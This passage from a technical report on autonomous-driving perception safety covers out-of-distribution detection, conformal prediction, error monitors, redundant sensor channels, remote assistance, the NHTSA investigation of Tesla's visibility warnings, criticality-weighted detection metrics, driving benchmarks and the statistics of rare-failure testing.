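Researchers often set a detector's threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar images and report the share of familiar ones it also flags. Suppose it flags 5% of familiar frames, and 1 frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million frames, it flags 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and about 49,995 familiar ones, so only about 1 flag in 527 is correct. At ten frames a second, the car would get a false flag every two seconds on average, too often to brake for each one.

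Even a perfect check for unfamiliar images would not reliably detect errors. A new advertisement on the side of a bus is unfamiliar but usually harmless, while many errors happen on images that closely resemble the training data. For example, when a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, every part of the scene is familiar. Similarly, if a network has learned to treat anything yellow as a road sign, its internal signals for a yellow raincoat may be close to those for ordinary road signs. In that case, the distance $d$ will be small and the program will not flag the image.

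### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. It works with any classifier, however poor. For a target of 90%, the steps are:

1. Collect labelled images that the network did not train on, for example $n = 99$ of them.
2. For each image, compute the score $s = 1 - c$, where $c$ is the network's confidence in the true label. A high score means that the network was badly wrong.
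3. Sort the scores and take the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the bottom, where $\alpha = 0.1$ is the permitted error rate. With 99 images this is the 90th smallest score. Call it $q$.
4. For a new image, output every label with a confidence of at least $1 - q$.

If $q$ is 0.7, the set includes every label with a confidence of at least 0.3. For an object that the network scores as 55% pedestrian, 35% cyclist and 10% road sign, the set contains pedestrian and cyclist, so the planner can prepare for both.

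The true label of the new image also has a score, although nobody knows it. If the new image comes from the same mix as the 99 others, this score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is among the 90 smallest with a probability of 90%, and whenever it is, the set contains the true label. In general,

$$P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where $C(X)$ is the set for features $X$. The probability averages over new images and also over possible choices of the 99 calibration images. For one particular choice, the actual coverage is typically within about 3 percentage points of 90%. With 1,000 images, it is typically within about 1 point.

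This is a marginal guarantee. If 90% of scenes are by day and the sets contain the true label in 95% of those, but in only 45% of scenes at night, the overall coverage is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$$

The guarantee holds even though the sets are wrong more than half the time at night. If the fleet switched to driving only at night, coverage would fall to 45%, because the new images would not come from the same mix as the calibration images.

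A conditional guarantee would require 90% coverage for every description $x$ separately. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, and Lei and Wasserman (2014), in *Distribution-Free Prediction Bands for Non-Parametric Regression*, proved that no method can achieve this usefully without assumptions about the data. To predict a number, such as the distance to the car ahead, the method would have to give intervals of infinite average length. For a classifier, it would have to include each possible label with a probability of at least 90%. The exact image $x$ almost certainly does not appear in the calibration data, and without assumptions, its labels could be quite different from those of similar images, so the method has to allow for every possibility.

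A weaker requirement is 90% coverage ($\alpha = 0.1$) in every group that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of cases. Overall coverage of $1 - \alpha\delta$ is enough, because even if all the errors fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most $\alpha\delta/\delta = \alpha$. Foygel Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that no method can do much better without further assumptions. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1 in 1,000 cases, including pedestrians in yellow raincoats, would therefore require overall coverage of about 99.99%. The prediction sets might then contain too many labels for the planner to use.

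Guarantees for a few chosen groups are much easier to obtain. Developers can run the four steps separately for day and night, giving each its own threshold and 90% coverage. The sets at night will be larger, which gives the planner a correct indication that perception is less certain. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) extends this approach to overlapping groups.

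For coverage of $1 - \alpha$, each group needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ labelled examples, which is 9 for 90% coverage but 999 for 99.9%. If 1 in 1,000 pedestrians wears a yellow raincoat, a random sample would need about a million pedestrians to include 999 who do. The car must also identify which group the current case belongs to. It can use a clock to tell night from day, but it can't apply the yellow-raincoat threshold to a pedestrian it hasn't detected.

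### Monitors that look for contradictions

A car can also find some errors by comparing outputs that ought to agree. In *Failing to Learn*, Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2017) built two monitors to find cars that a camera-based detector had missed. The first tracks each detected car, predicts its place in the next frame, and records a possible miss if no detection overlaps that place by at least 50%. The second uses two cameras mounted side by side. It calculates where each car detected in the right-hand image should appear in the left-hand one, and records a possible miss if the detector reports nothing there.

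Some of these disagreements are false alarms, because the tracker can drift or the detector may have reported a car that didn't exist. A small classifier therefore judges each disagreement from simple features, such as the position and size of the box and the number of other boxes that overlap it. The team trained the system on images from a video game and also tested it on KITTI, a collection of recordings from real streets. The table gives average precision on KITTI, where 1 is perfect:

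| Detector | Frames, every disagreement | Frames, with classifier | Cameras, every disagreement | Cameras, with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

If a monitor flags every disagreement, its average precision is the share of flags that are real misses. So without the classifier, between 13% and 46% of the flags were false alarms.

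The scores cover only cars that caused a disagreement, so 0.94 is not the share of all missed cars that the monitor finds. A car missed in every frame or in both cameras causes no disagreement, so neither monitor would reveal detector B's misses. Ramanagopal and colleagues intended the method largely for searching a fleet's recordings, where finding a miss late is still useful. They point out that on the road, detecting a car ten frames after it starts pulling out of a driveway may be too late to prevent a collision.

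Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, compare whole modules. In their simplest example, a camera module and a lidar module each list the obstacles they detect, and a third module combines the lists. A disagreement between two lists shows that at least one is wrong but not which one. One of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain the results of all the comparisons. For example, if the lidar and combined lists agree with each other but not with the camera list, the smallest explanation is that the camera list is wrong.

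The smallest explanation can be wrong. In this example, the lidar could have missed a pedestrian and the combining module could have copied the mistake. Antonante and colleagues build on a classical result that a network of processors that test one another needs at least $2t + 1$ processors to be sure of identifying up to $t$ faulty ones. If most modules can fail together, comparing them does not reliably reveal which are at fault.

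The monitors were tested on Baidu's Apollo driving software in simulations of several realistic failures. Some gave enough warning to stop the car before a crash, and the calculations typically took less than five milliseconds.

False alarms are also a problem for these monitors. A monitor that checks ten times a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks will raise about 36 false alarms an hour. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before braking, but this uses up stopping distance, and false alarms in neighbouring frames are often correlated, as misses are.

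### Redundant channels and common causes

A car with redundant channels may not need to recognise a failure at all. Suppose it has two separate detection systems and brakes if either reports a pedestrian. If each misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and the misses are independent, both miss the same person only once in 100 million. But a thick fog, for example, could make both fail together, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*. If a share $\beta$ of each channel's failures have a common cause and the rest are independent, the chance that both fail is

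$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

where $p$ is the failure rate of one channel. For $p$ = 1 in 10,000, the results are:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two channels fail together | Three channels fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 9 million | about 1 in 10 million |
| 1% | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 1 million |
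| 10% | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

If the two channels share only 1% of their failures, the pair fails about a hundred times as often as it would if the failures were independent. A third channel that shares the same common causes adds almost no reliability. If the car brakes whenever any channel reports a pedestrian, it also brakes for every channel's false alarms. Requiring two channels to agree would remove many of those, but the car would miss more pedestrians.

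In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) describe the same effect using the correlation $\rho$ between the two channels' failures. If both channels have the same small failure rate $p$, the probability that they fail together is about $\rho p + p^2$, so a correlation of 0.01 gives the same 1 in a million.

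To see how correlated real networks are, they trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and small photographs. The two networks in a pair had either the same or different training images, designs and methods of setting the initial weights. The last two columns of the table follow from the exact form of the formula, $\rho p(1-p) + p^2$, if both networks are equally accurate:

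| Task | Data, design and initial weights | Average error | Correlation | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same | 8.8% | 0.71 | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Letters | Different | 10.4% | 0.58 | 6.5% | 1.1% |
| Photographs | Same | 27.7% | 0.73 | 22.3% | 7.7% |
| Photographs | Different | 33.7% | 0.65 | 25.9% | 11.4% |

Nearly all the drop in correlation came from using different training images. However, the networks in the less correlated pairs were also less accurate, so they failed together just as often on the letters and more often on the photographs. Gottschalk and colleagues could bring the average correlation down to zero by training networks specifically to make different mistakes, but again the individual networks got worse.

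The correlation also depended on the networks' confidence. It was close to 1 for the images on which the two networks were most confident, so if one was wrong, the other almost always was too. It was between 0.23 and 0.45 for the images on which they were least confident. Wrong labels may explain part of this difference, because two networks that correctly recognise a mislabelled letter both count as failing.

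These networks fail far more often than any usable pedestrian detector, and a detector's rarer failures might be more or less correlated than theirs. Gottschalk and colleagues also roughly imitated different sensors by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to match independent channels. A camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so their failures could be less correlated.

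Showing that the correlation $\rho$ is low enough takes a lot of data. Engineers could show with 95% confidence that a single channel misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases by testing it on about 30,000 without a miss. To claim that the pair misses 1 in 100 million, they would also have to show that $\rho$ is no larger than about 1 in 10,000. With the statistical method that Gottschalk and colleagues use, this takes nearly 400 million cases. Testing the pair directly would take about 300 million cases, with no joint misses.

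Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, measured shared errors in object detectors used for driving. They collected images in a driving simulator and tested combinations of several detectors, or "versions". They also ran one detector on images from several cameras, spaced 30 centimetres apart. For each object they counted whether at least one version was right and whether all were. A false alarm also counted as an object:

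| Number of versions | At least one detector right | All detectors right | At least one camera right | All cameras right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| 2 | 90.4% | 72.5% | 84.5% | 76.7% |
| 3 | 93.2% | 70.0% | 86.7% | 73.9% |
| 5 | 95.6% | 62.8% | 90.3% | 68.7% |

All five detectors were wrong on the same 4.4% of objects. If each had been wrong on about 19% of objects independently of the others, all five would have been wrong together on about 0.03%.

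Similar detectors shared more errors. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, two members of the same family, were both wrong about 14.5% of objects, compared with 7.1% for FCOS and SSD, which have different designs. If the detectors in each pair are about equally accurate, the correlations between their errors are roughly 0.7 and 0.2. At least one of FCOS and SSD was right about 92.9% of objects, compared with 86.9% for a group of three YOLO detectors. The correlation for missed objects alone may be higher, because a false alarm by a single detector counts as an error that the others avoided.

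The 95.6% also assumes that the car can always pick the correct detector. In practice, it needs a voting rule. Nagao and Machida tried accepting an object if any detector reported it, if at least half did, or only if all did. With all five detectors, the mean average precision was 0.563, 0.559 and 0.410, respectively. RetinaNet, the best single detector, scored 0.588, so adding the other four lowered the score under all three rules. The best combination in this series, four detectors with a majority vote, scored 0.609, only slightly higher than RetinaNet. The results come from one simulated town, and other ways of combining detections might do better.

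### Remote assistance

When a driverless car's software can't resolve a situation, the last backup is usually a remote assistant in an office. Koopman argues that robotaxis currently need these assistants for general use, and that four things have to go right for the arrangement to be safe.

First, the car must detect that it needs help. If it is confident but wrong, it will keep driving without requesting help. Koopman considers this detection problem far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident about edge cases.

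The assistant then has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A live picture of a person on the ground doesn't show whether the car hit them or they tripped, and a "road closed" sign may be a quarter of a mile behind the car.

The third condition is enough time and control to fix the problem. Koopman estimates that it can take tens of seconds or longer to understand a complex scene. At 50 km/h, a car reaches a pedestrian 50 metres ahead in 3.6 seconds, so remote assistance can help a stopped car but not one about to hit someone. Company policy may also forbid staff from moving the car remotely.

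Finally, remote assistants make mistakes that the car cannot correct, as a Waymo assistant did in an Austin incident involving a school bus. If a car needs help because it can't determine whether a traffic light is red, it can't check the assistant's answer. Koopman therefore wants companies to train and monitor assistants as safety-critical workers.

Koopman says every incident in the news involves a failure of one of these conditions. This is nearly true by definition, since any crash in which the car acted alone counts as a failure to ask for help in time. The conditions are more useful as a list of things to measure, such as how often a car keeps driving when it should have asked for help.

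Staffing is also a problem when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute to handle. On average, about 17 assistants are busy. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and all 1,000 cars send requests at the same time, 20 assistants would need 50 minutes to handle them. Koopman says companies should plan for such surges, as well as for hurricanes and earthquakes.

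### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

The driver is the human backup in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and must watch the road and take over when necessary. The software checks for signs that camera visibility has deteriorated and is supposed to warn the driver. Since October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating whether it warns drivers in time.

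Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021 and introduced a system to detect degraded visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes in conditions such as glare and airborne dust that killed one person and injured another. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD did not detect that common conditions had impaired its view, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more such crashes, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports that six possibly related crashes are under review.

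Glare could both hide a vehicle from FSD and prevent the warning, because FSD depends on its cameras to detect vehicles and presumably also to detect poor visibility. Radar is much less sensitive to sunlight and fog, so it could provide a check that doesn't fail for the same reason.

Tesla started work on an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that "direct photon counting", a new way of processing camera data, eliminates the problem with glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

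That month, NHTSA (2026) moved the case to a more advanced stage, an engineering analysis, to assess whether the system detects degraded visibility and alerts drivers early enough for them to respond. In July, the agency asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how long the software takes to recognise each kind of obstruction and how long it then takes to warn the driver. It also asked which conditions the system can't recognise at all, and how far away it can detect objects in fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Another request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone.

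快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the website Electrek, says that Tesla had to reply by 12 August or face fines of up to $27,874 a day. It adds that the investigation covers a 2024 change that turned the visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its sound. An engineering analysis is the last step before the agency closes a case or seeks a recall.

The investigation still appeared to be open in mid-October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it as covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The article is mainly about a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility contributed to the crash.

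Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles are not enough to calculate how often the warning fails. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes, so NHTSA believes the true number could be higher. The agency has asked for monthly mileage with and without FSD, but calculating a failure rate in fog or glare would also require the miles driven in those conditions.

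## Scoring perception by the objects that matter

Developers usually compare detectors on recorded scenes long before any of them controls a car. The standard score, *mean average precision* (mAP), does not include how fast an object is moving or whether it is in the car's path. Researchers have proposed scores that include both.

### How mean average precision works

A detector reports each object as a box with a confidence. To decide whether a reported box $D$ is correct, a program compares it with the true box $G$ that a person has drawn around the object. The usual measure is *intersection over union*:

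$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Benchmarks often count a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5 or 0.7. Suppose a detector places a 4-metre-long car 0.7 metres too far away. The predicted and true boxes overlap for 3.3 of the 4.7 metres they cover together, so the IoU is 0.70 and the detection counts as correct. The IoU would be the same if the detector placed the car 0.7 metres too near, though that mistake is safer.

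The program then sorts the reports by confidence and works down the list, recalculating precision and recall after each one. Here is a detector that makes five reports in a scene with four pedestrians:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.30 | No | 60% | 75% |

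*Average precision* (AP) is the area under the curve of precision $P$ against recall $R$:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 P(R)\, dR$$

Benchmarks usually smooth the curve first, giving each level of recall the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. In the example, precision is 100% for recall up to 50%, and 75% for recall between 50% and 75%. Beyond that it is zero, because the detector never finds the fourth pedestrian. The AP is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.69$. The program repeats this for cars, cyclists and every other class, and mAP is the mean of the results.

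Another common score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single confidence threshold, $F1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector above has an F1 of 0.75.

None of these calculations uses an object's speed or direction. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that AP counts all objects within a set range equally, so distance matters only as a cut-off.

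### A parked car and a child

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h through a scene with four other cars and four pedestrians. One of the cars is parked in a side street 45 metres away, and one of the pedestrians is a child in the road ahead. A detector finds seven of the eight objects and raises no false alarms:

| | Misses the parked car | Misses the child |
|---|---|---|
| AP for cars | 0.75 | 1.00 |
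| AP for pedestrians | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| mAP | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The two mistakes lower mAP by the same amount because the scene has as many cars as pedestrians. With 40 cars and four pedestrians, missing a pedestrian would lower mAP ten times as much as missing a car, since each class has equal weight. But missing an adult on the far pavement would still lower it as much as missing the child.

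The scores also don't reflect how long a miss lasts. If the same ten pedestrians, one of them a child, appear in each of ten frames, there are 100 boxes to find. A detector that misses each pedestrian once has a recall of 90%, and so does one that misses the child in all ten frames and nobody else. A tracker can usually cover the single misses, but in the second case the car may hit the child.

### Scores based on a planner

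Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed measuring how much a detector's errors change the path a car would plan. They trained a network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths. From a map and the objects nearby, it predicts how likely the car is to be in each 0.3-metre square at a series of moments over the next four seconds or so. The network runs once with the true objects, which gives probabilities $P$, and once with the detector's output, which gives $Q$. The score, called PKL, adds up the differences over all squares $x$ and moments $t$:

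$$\mathrm{PKL} = \sum_t \sum_x P_t(x) \ln \frac{P_t(x)}{Q_t(x)}$$

A perfect detector scores zero. Suppose the planner can only brake or drive on, and assigns braking a probability of 90% when given the true objects. If the detector misses the parked car, that probability might fall to 89%, which gives a PKL of 0.0005. If it misses the child, the probability might fall to 5%, which gives a PKL of 2.4.

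Philion and colleagues compared PKL with the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which averages mAP with a measure of how accurately the detector places and sizes the objects it finds. When they deleted vehicles from recorded scenes, NDS was about the same whichever vehicles they deleted, but PKL was worse when the missing vehicles were close or fast. They also asked online workers to judge which of two sets of artificial errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and NDS ranked the sets differently. The workers' choices matched PKL's ranking 79% of the time, although some of their comments suggested they had misunderstood the task.

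A PKL score is only as good as its planner. If the planner has never learned to brake for a child, its plan will be the same whether or not the detector finds her, so missing her won't affect the score. In the 2020 version, the planner receives detected objects as plain boxes on a map, so it can tell a child from a car only by size and movement. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that such scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner.

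PKL also measures a change of plan whether or not the change is dangerous. In the two-option example, a phantom obstacle that raised the probability of braking on an empty road from 5% to 90% would score 2.0, nearly as high as missing the child. Philion and colleagues do not recommend PKL as the only score, noting that a robotaxi needs to detect even people on the pavement who don't affect its path.

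### Scores weighted by criticality

Other researchers calculate the danger of each missed object directly. The method in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025), first presented in 2020, predicts where each object will move while the car brakes. If an undetected object would come too close, the method multiplies the score by 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for a risk of serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

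A successor from the same university, described by Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, gives each object a *criticality* $C$, which depends on the time to collision (TTC) in seconds:

$$C = \frac{1}{1 + e^{3(\mathrm{TTC} - 2.5)}}$$

Criticality is 0.99 one second before a collision, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Similar formulas cover near misses and vehicles behind, and the highest value is used. A pedestrian has a criticality of 1 within a radius of four seconds' walk, or 5 to 6 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in under half a second, so under this rule alone a pedestrian would be rated critical too late for the car to stop.

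Each object also has a severity $I$ between 0 and 1, which Gamerdinger and colleagues derive from crash statistics. They multiply the two to get a weight $w = C \times I$ for each missed object. The object safety score is

$$S_{\mathrm{obj}} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + w_2 + \dots}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + c_2 + \dots}$$

where $c$ is criticality and $w_0$ belongs to the most serious case. A second score rates lane detection, and the final EPSM score combines the two, giving more influence to the worse one.

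In Gamerdinger and colleagues' main example, a car approaches an intersection and the detector misses a vehicle coming from the left on a collision course. The object safety score falls from 0.74 in frame 1 to 0.04 in frame 28 as the vehicles get closer. The F1 score stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other objects. They constructed this scenario to illustrate their metric, using a simulated sensor whose misses they could control, so it shows that the scores can disagree but not how often they do.

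They also applied the simulated sensor to 159 crash scenarios, with 4,995 frames, from the DeepAccident dataset. The average F1 was 0.974, and the object safety score averaged 0.697, with a minimum of 0.019. According to the paper, the two kinds of score agree in most scenarios.

The severity formula has odd consequences. For a pedestrian of age $A$ hit at $V$ km/h, the probability of serious injury is

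$$P = \frac{e^z}{1+e^z}, \quad z = -2.9893 + 0.0013V^2 + 0.0286A$$

At 50 km/h, the risk of serious injury is 62% for a child of eight and 93% for a person of 80, which EPSM converts into severities of about 0.50 and 0.74. EPSM therefore penalizes missing the child less than missing the older person. If the missed child is the only critical object and lane detection is perfect, the final score is about 0.57. On EPSM's scale, that score means "bad, low probability of minor injuries", even though the formula gives a 62% risk of serious injury.

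*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) scores a missed object by the hardest braking it will require, and a phantom object by the speed the car loses because of it, without estimating injuries. These scores take account of how long an error lasts. To stop for a stationary object at distance $d$, a car at speed $v$ has to brake at $v^2/2d$. A car at 50 km/h needs 3.2 m/s² if it detects a child at 30 metres, but 9.6 m/s² if it keeps missing her until she is 10 metres away, which is close to the limit of the tyres on a dry road.

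### Separate scores for each group

Developers can also keep recall and calculate it separately for each group $g$ of objects, then report the lowest result:

$$R_g = \frac{\mathrm{TP}_g}{\mathrm{TP}_g + \mathrm{FN}_g}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{worst}} = \min_g R_g$$

Here $\mathrm{TP}_g$ is the number of objects in the group that the detector finds and $\mathrm{FN}_g$ the number it misses. Nagao and Machida mention a metric called R3 that computes this recall by level of risk. Suppose a test has 10,000 pedestrians, 20 of them in the car's path. If the detector misses ten pedestrians, five of them in the path, overall recall is 99.9% but recall in the path is 75%.

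This method needs no planner and no weights for injuries, but somebody must choose the groups, as in worst-group training. Small groups also give imprecise results. If a detector finds 15 of 20 pedestrians, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from 51% to 91%. Precision is harder to split by group, because a falsely detected pedestrian has no real age or clothing to group it by.

### Do the new scores predict safer driving?

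A detector that places an obstacle too far away can make a car brake late. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a score that falls when the reported box is farther away than the object or fails to cover it as seen from the car, and averages this score with NDS. In the group's earlier simulations, the combined score correlated with the collision rate at 0.93, compared with 0.81 for NDS alone and 0.70 for mAP.

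*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found that planner-based scores predicted driving performance less well than conventional detection scores. The average shift in the planned path had a correlation of 0.78 with driving performance in simulation. Scores based on mAP correlated more strongly, and NDS correlated more strongly than plain mAP. The study used a single planner, PlanT, and another planner might rely on different details of the objects. The result is still good evidence for keeping the conventional scores, which can rank detectors by their average effect on driving even if they hide a dangerous miss.

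The choice of weights can also decide which detector scores higher. Suppose a scene has three objects with a criticality of 1. One detector misses a single object with a severity of 0.5, and another misses all three, each with a severity of 0.3. The second detector scores higher with EPSM's weights of 16, 4 and 1 (0.70 to 0.62), but the first scores higher with equal weights (0.83 to 0.70). EPSM's weights reflect the reasonable view that one grave miss is worse than several minor ones, but their exact values are a judgement.

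Finally, developers usually average the new scores over a dataset, which can hide rare failures again. If a detector misses the child in one scene in 1,000, with a PKL of 2.4 in that scene and 0 in the rest, its average is 0.0024. A detector that changes every plan by a harmless 0.0024 has the same average. Reporting the worst scenes alongside the average would distinguish the two detectors.

### Open-loop and closed-loop scores

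End-to-end systems may not produce a list of objects, so developers score the planned path instead. In an *open-loop* test, the system plans from recorded images, and a program compares the plan with what the human driver did or checks it against the recorded scene. In a *closed-loop* test, the system drives in a simulator and must deal with the results of its own mistakes.

The simplest open-loop score is the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out that this score can penalise a harmless alternative. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared it with results on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive for seven systems. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, but their table gives −0.14. A useful error score should have a correlation close to −1, and neither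 figure is statistically significant.

NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, has a better open-loop score:

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC} \times \mathrm{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC} + 2\,\mathrm{C} + 5\,\mathrm{EP}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the plan causes a collision, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road. The other terms reward a safe time to collision, comfort and progress. Across eight systems, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the combined score and the Bench2Drive score. The correlation was 0.83 for the progress term alone and only 0.45 for the collision term, partly because all eight systems scored at least 97.8% on collisions.

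SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving. However, they say the version of Bench2Drive they used excludes those penalties from the driving score, so the cause remains unclear.

Bench2Drive has faults of its own. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that Bench2Drive's controller often replaces a system's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. Removing this help on ten routes cut the score of one system, UniAD, from 53.4 to 19.8, but left that of another, VAD, at about 52. With the original controller, a program that ignored all sensor data and followed the route at 5 metres per second scored 48.6. Bench2Drive's comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time a car spent standing still. UniAD already came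 last in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so correcting its score alone would not change the 0.90, but the other systems' scores might change too.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, tried to make open-loop tests more like real driving. Their method, now part of NAVSIM v2, scores a four-second plan, then has the system plan again from artificial images of the scene, viewed from points around where the human driver was after four seconds. Results count more for points closer to the end of the system's first plan. Across 83 planners, the method's scores explained 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for the best single-stage test. But the planners received the true positions of all objects, and the closed-loop drives lasted only eight seconds, so the comparison doesn't show how well the method predicts the effects of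 perception errors or of mistakes that build up over a longer drive.

Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested systems with high NAVSIM scores on ordinary turns at junctions. On NAVSIM itself, the plans of the four systems below succeeded in 86% to 95% of turns. The table shows how many turns they completed in three closed-loop simulators built from recordings of real streets:

| System | NAVSIM v2 score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
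|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The system with the lowest NAVSIM score, garage, completed the most turns in two of the simulators. The pass rule was more lenient in the simulators than on NAVSIM, so the true gap may be larger. Artificial images could make driving harder for the systems, and the human result can't rule this out because it is a replay that doesn't use the images. Gao and colleagues say they checked for this and found that image faults did not explain the failures.

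An overall closed-loop score can also hide these failures. WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 on HUGSIM, yet one completes 68% of the turns and the other 51%. The overall score depends mainly on how a system reacts to scripted traffic, which most HUGSIM scenarios add.

On HUGSIM, Gao and colleagues also started each turn in eight slightly different ways, for example half a metre to one side or 1 metre per second faster. This comes close to measuring instance-level reliability. Most systems passed from some starts and failed from others on 23% to 41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%. They also took 44 turns that WA-JEPA had completed from all eight starts and rotated the car by 4° towards the outside of the turn as it entered the junction. WA-JEPA then failed 14 of them.

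## Testing for failures too rare to meet on the road

A benchmark score can rank driving systems, but a safety claim usually needs a failure rate, such as fewer than 1 miss per 10,000 pedestrians. If failures are that rare, engineers may test for weeks without seeing one. They then have to work out what failure rate they can claim from a test with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If this chance is 5% or less, a system that fails at rate $p$ or higher would rarely produce such a record, so engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $p$. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives

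$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$ for small $p$. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in one situation, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, the car needs about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If it fails once, the total rises to about 47,000, and if it fails twice, to about 63,000.

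Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, apply this formula to whole fleets. In 2013, US traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to support the claim that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The report also calculates the miles needed for two harder tasks and for less serious events:

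| Task | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate with a clean record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate equal to the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row requires about $(1.96/0.2)^2 = 96$ events, and 96 deaths at the human rate take 8.8 billion miles. The third row uses

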